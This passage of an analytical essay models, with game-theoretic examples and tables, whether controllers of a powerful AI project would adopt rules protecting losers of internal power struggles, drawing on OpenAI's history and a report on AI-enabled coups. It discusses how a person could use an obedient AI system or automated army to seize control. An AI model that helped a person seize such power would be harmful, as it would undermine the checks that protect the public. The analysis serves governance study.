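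The loser must also have enough time to use the rule. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued six years later, and the court never ruled on the substance of his complaint. A deadline of a few years for suing is reasonable in ordinary business but would be dangerous in a group whose members might live for centuries and might not discover a hidden breach for decades.

### Why not strike first?

Fear can also lead a member to attack before his colleagues do. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

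Suppose two members share 100 equally. A fight would destroy 20, and whoever strikes first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Under a protective rule, the winner gives 20 to the loser.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody strikes | 50 | 50 |
| A member strikes first | 48 | 44 |
| His colleague strikes first | 32 | 36 |
| He should strike if the chance that his colleague will is above | 11% | 43% |

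Without the rule, a small suspicion is enough to start a fight that neither member wants. The rule makes both more willing to wait, because it reduces the gain from winning and the harm from losing. But even this rule will not prevent a fight once each member thinks there is an even chance that the other will attack, so Schelling's problem is a reason to adopt a rule early.

It also matters who provides the loser's 20. If the public paid for it and the winner kept the full 80, striking first would be worth 56, which is more than peace is worth. A generous pension for defeated plotters could then cause a fight, when it was meant only to make losing one less harmful. The rule therefore has to limit the winner's gains as well as the loser's losses.

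### Why not buy a private way out?

A worried member may not want a protective rule if he can get money abroad, a promise of asylum or an AI system that obeys only him. He can arrange these more easily than a constitution, and without his colleagues' consent. Brockman and Sutskever's remark about their equity suggests how tempting such private protections are. They had let the prospect of wealth distract them from the question of control, and had been on friendly terms with everyone involved.

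In the formula, a private exit lowers L, the harm that only a rule could prevent. If a member faces a 40 per cent risk of losing 50 but has already protected 40 of it, a perfectly reliable rule is worth 4 to him (40 per cent of the remaining 10), so he won't give up 6 for it.

However, most private exits work only while someone else enforces the law. Shares have value only if a court recognises them, and asylum helps only if the winner can't reach the country that grants it. A personal AI system needs chips and electricity, which the winner may be able to cut off. The owner's colleagues may also see such a system as a weapon, as Mexico's presidents saw General Cedillo's armed farmers.

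This reply is convincing if the winner would control all or nearly all of the world. If he would control only one company or country, a rich member with a second passport might reasonably decide that his money and passport protect him well enough.

### Why protect everybody else?

The members could protect only themselves, for example by promising every former member a pension and immunity from arrest. Most rulers who wrote protective rules after past purges did something like this. A defeated member also isn't quite an ordinary person, since he may have money, famous friends and secrets the winner doesn't want revealed.

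But a winner can often take away the status that a special protection depends on, as happened to the Chinese officers who lost their seats in the legislature. He can't get around a rule this way if it protects everyone regardless of status. He also can't keep a secret police force to use against the public and credibly promise never to use it on a former colleague. General courts also have more defenders, since judges, lawyers and millions of citizens would notice if they closed.

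An example shows how much this reliability is worth. Suppose a rule protecting only insiders is 70 per cent likely to hold and a rule protecting everyone is 90 per cent likely to hold. A member with a 40 per cent chance of losing 50 units has an expected loss of 20, so the insiders' rule is worth 14 to him and the general rule 18. He should be willing to give up as many as 4 more units to protect the public too. If he would lose more than that from general rights, for instance because he would have to face elections, his fear justifies only the insiders' rule.

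Concern for his family may push him further. His children, friends and later descendants will mostly be ordinary people, and he can't name them all in an immunity clause. This matters more if he expects the group's arrangements to last for centuries. But the argument depends on how much he cares about these people, and many rulers have found positions for their children instead.

Even if a controller accepts general rights, he may accept only those that a defeated colleague would need, such as a fair trial, secure property and freedom to leave the country. He is much less likely to accept a right to vote the whole group out of power, because it creates a new way for all the members to lose at once.

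### Two imagined groups

The argument is strongest when the members are nearly equal in power, they do not yet know who will hold which position, the rule is enforceable, and no member can easily escape the danger on their own.

Suppose five founders of an AI project expect a split that will push out two of them, but none can guess which two. Starting or changing the AI requires four of their five keys, so any rule they adopt is 70 per cent likely to hold. Nearly all their wealth is in the project. In a second case, a president and four associates control the AI. Because the president commands the automated army, rules are unreliable. He runs only a small risk of losing a split, while each associate runs a large one but has enough money abroad to live well in exile.

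| | Each founder | The president | Each associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing | 40% | 5% | 60% |
| Harm that only a rule would prevent | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Chance that the rule holds | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| What the rule is worth | 14 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| What he must give up for it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The founders should all agree. Nobody around the president wants a protective rule, and the associates are less interested in one than the founders, even though the associates are in more danger.

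Suppose the president then gains the power to seize money abroad. A rule is now worth 9 to each associate, so fear leads all four to want one. But the president still doesn't, since even a perfect rule would be worth only 2.5 to him. The associates can't make him accept one, so the group adopts no rule. They can submit, flee or strike first.

The founders could end up in the same position. If one of them took charge of security and quietly collected two more keys, his risk would fall and a rule would become less likely to protect the others. All five might therefore be willing to sign only for a short time, and during that time they might see no reason to worry.

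### Checks on everyone, or a race for control?

In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are fairly hopeful that shared fear could lead to protective rules. They argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections while nobody knows who would end up in control. They also argue that if a broad consensus formed now, powerful people could keep one another in check. They accept that a leader might remove many of the safeguards on his way to power, but they think some would be hard for one person to remove. They add that a leader may never consider seizing power if he sees no clear opportunity.

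OpenAI's history supports a darker view. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, who led Google's laboratory DeepMind. They used this fear to argue for checks on Musk, whereas Altman had used a similar worry to argue for entering the race.

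A frightened leader can also corrupt the safeguards. If he believes a rival faction might use AI to take over, he may put his own supporters in charge of inspecting the laboratories, which would give that faction more reason to be afraid.

Both views can be right about different relationships. People who have to keep working together, and who would all be vulnerable to the same winner, have reason to limit that winner's power. People who can leave and build their own system have reason to race the others. OpenAI's founders did some of each. Those who stayed kept a board that could remove any of them, and Musk eventually started a competitor. If the members of an AI project can easily do what Musk did, they will probably find it harder to agree on rules, and any rules they adopt will not bind those who leave.

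Fear of a race led OpenAI to make one unusual promise to outsiders. Its 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter as its principles. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding.
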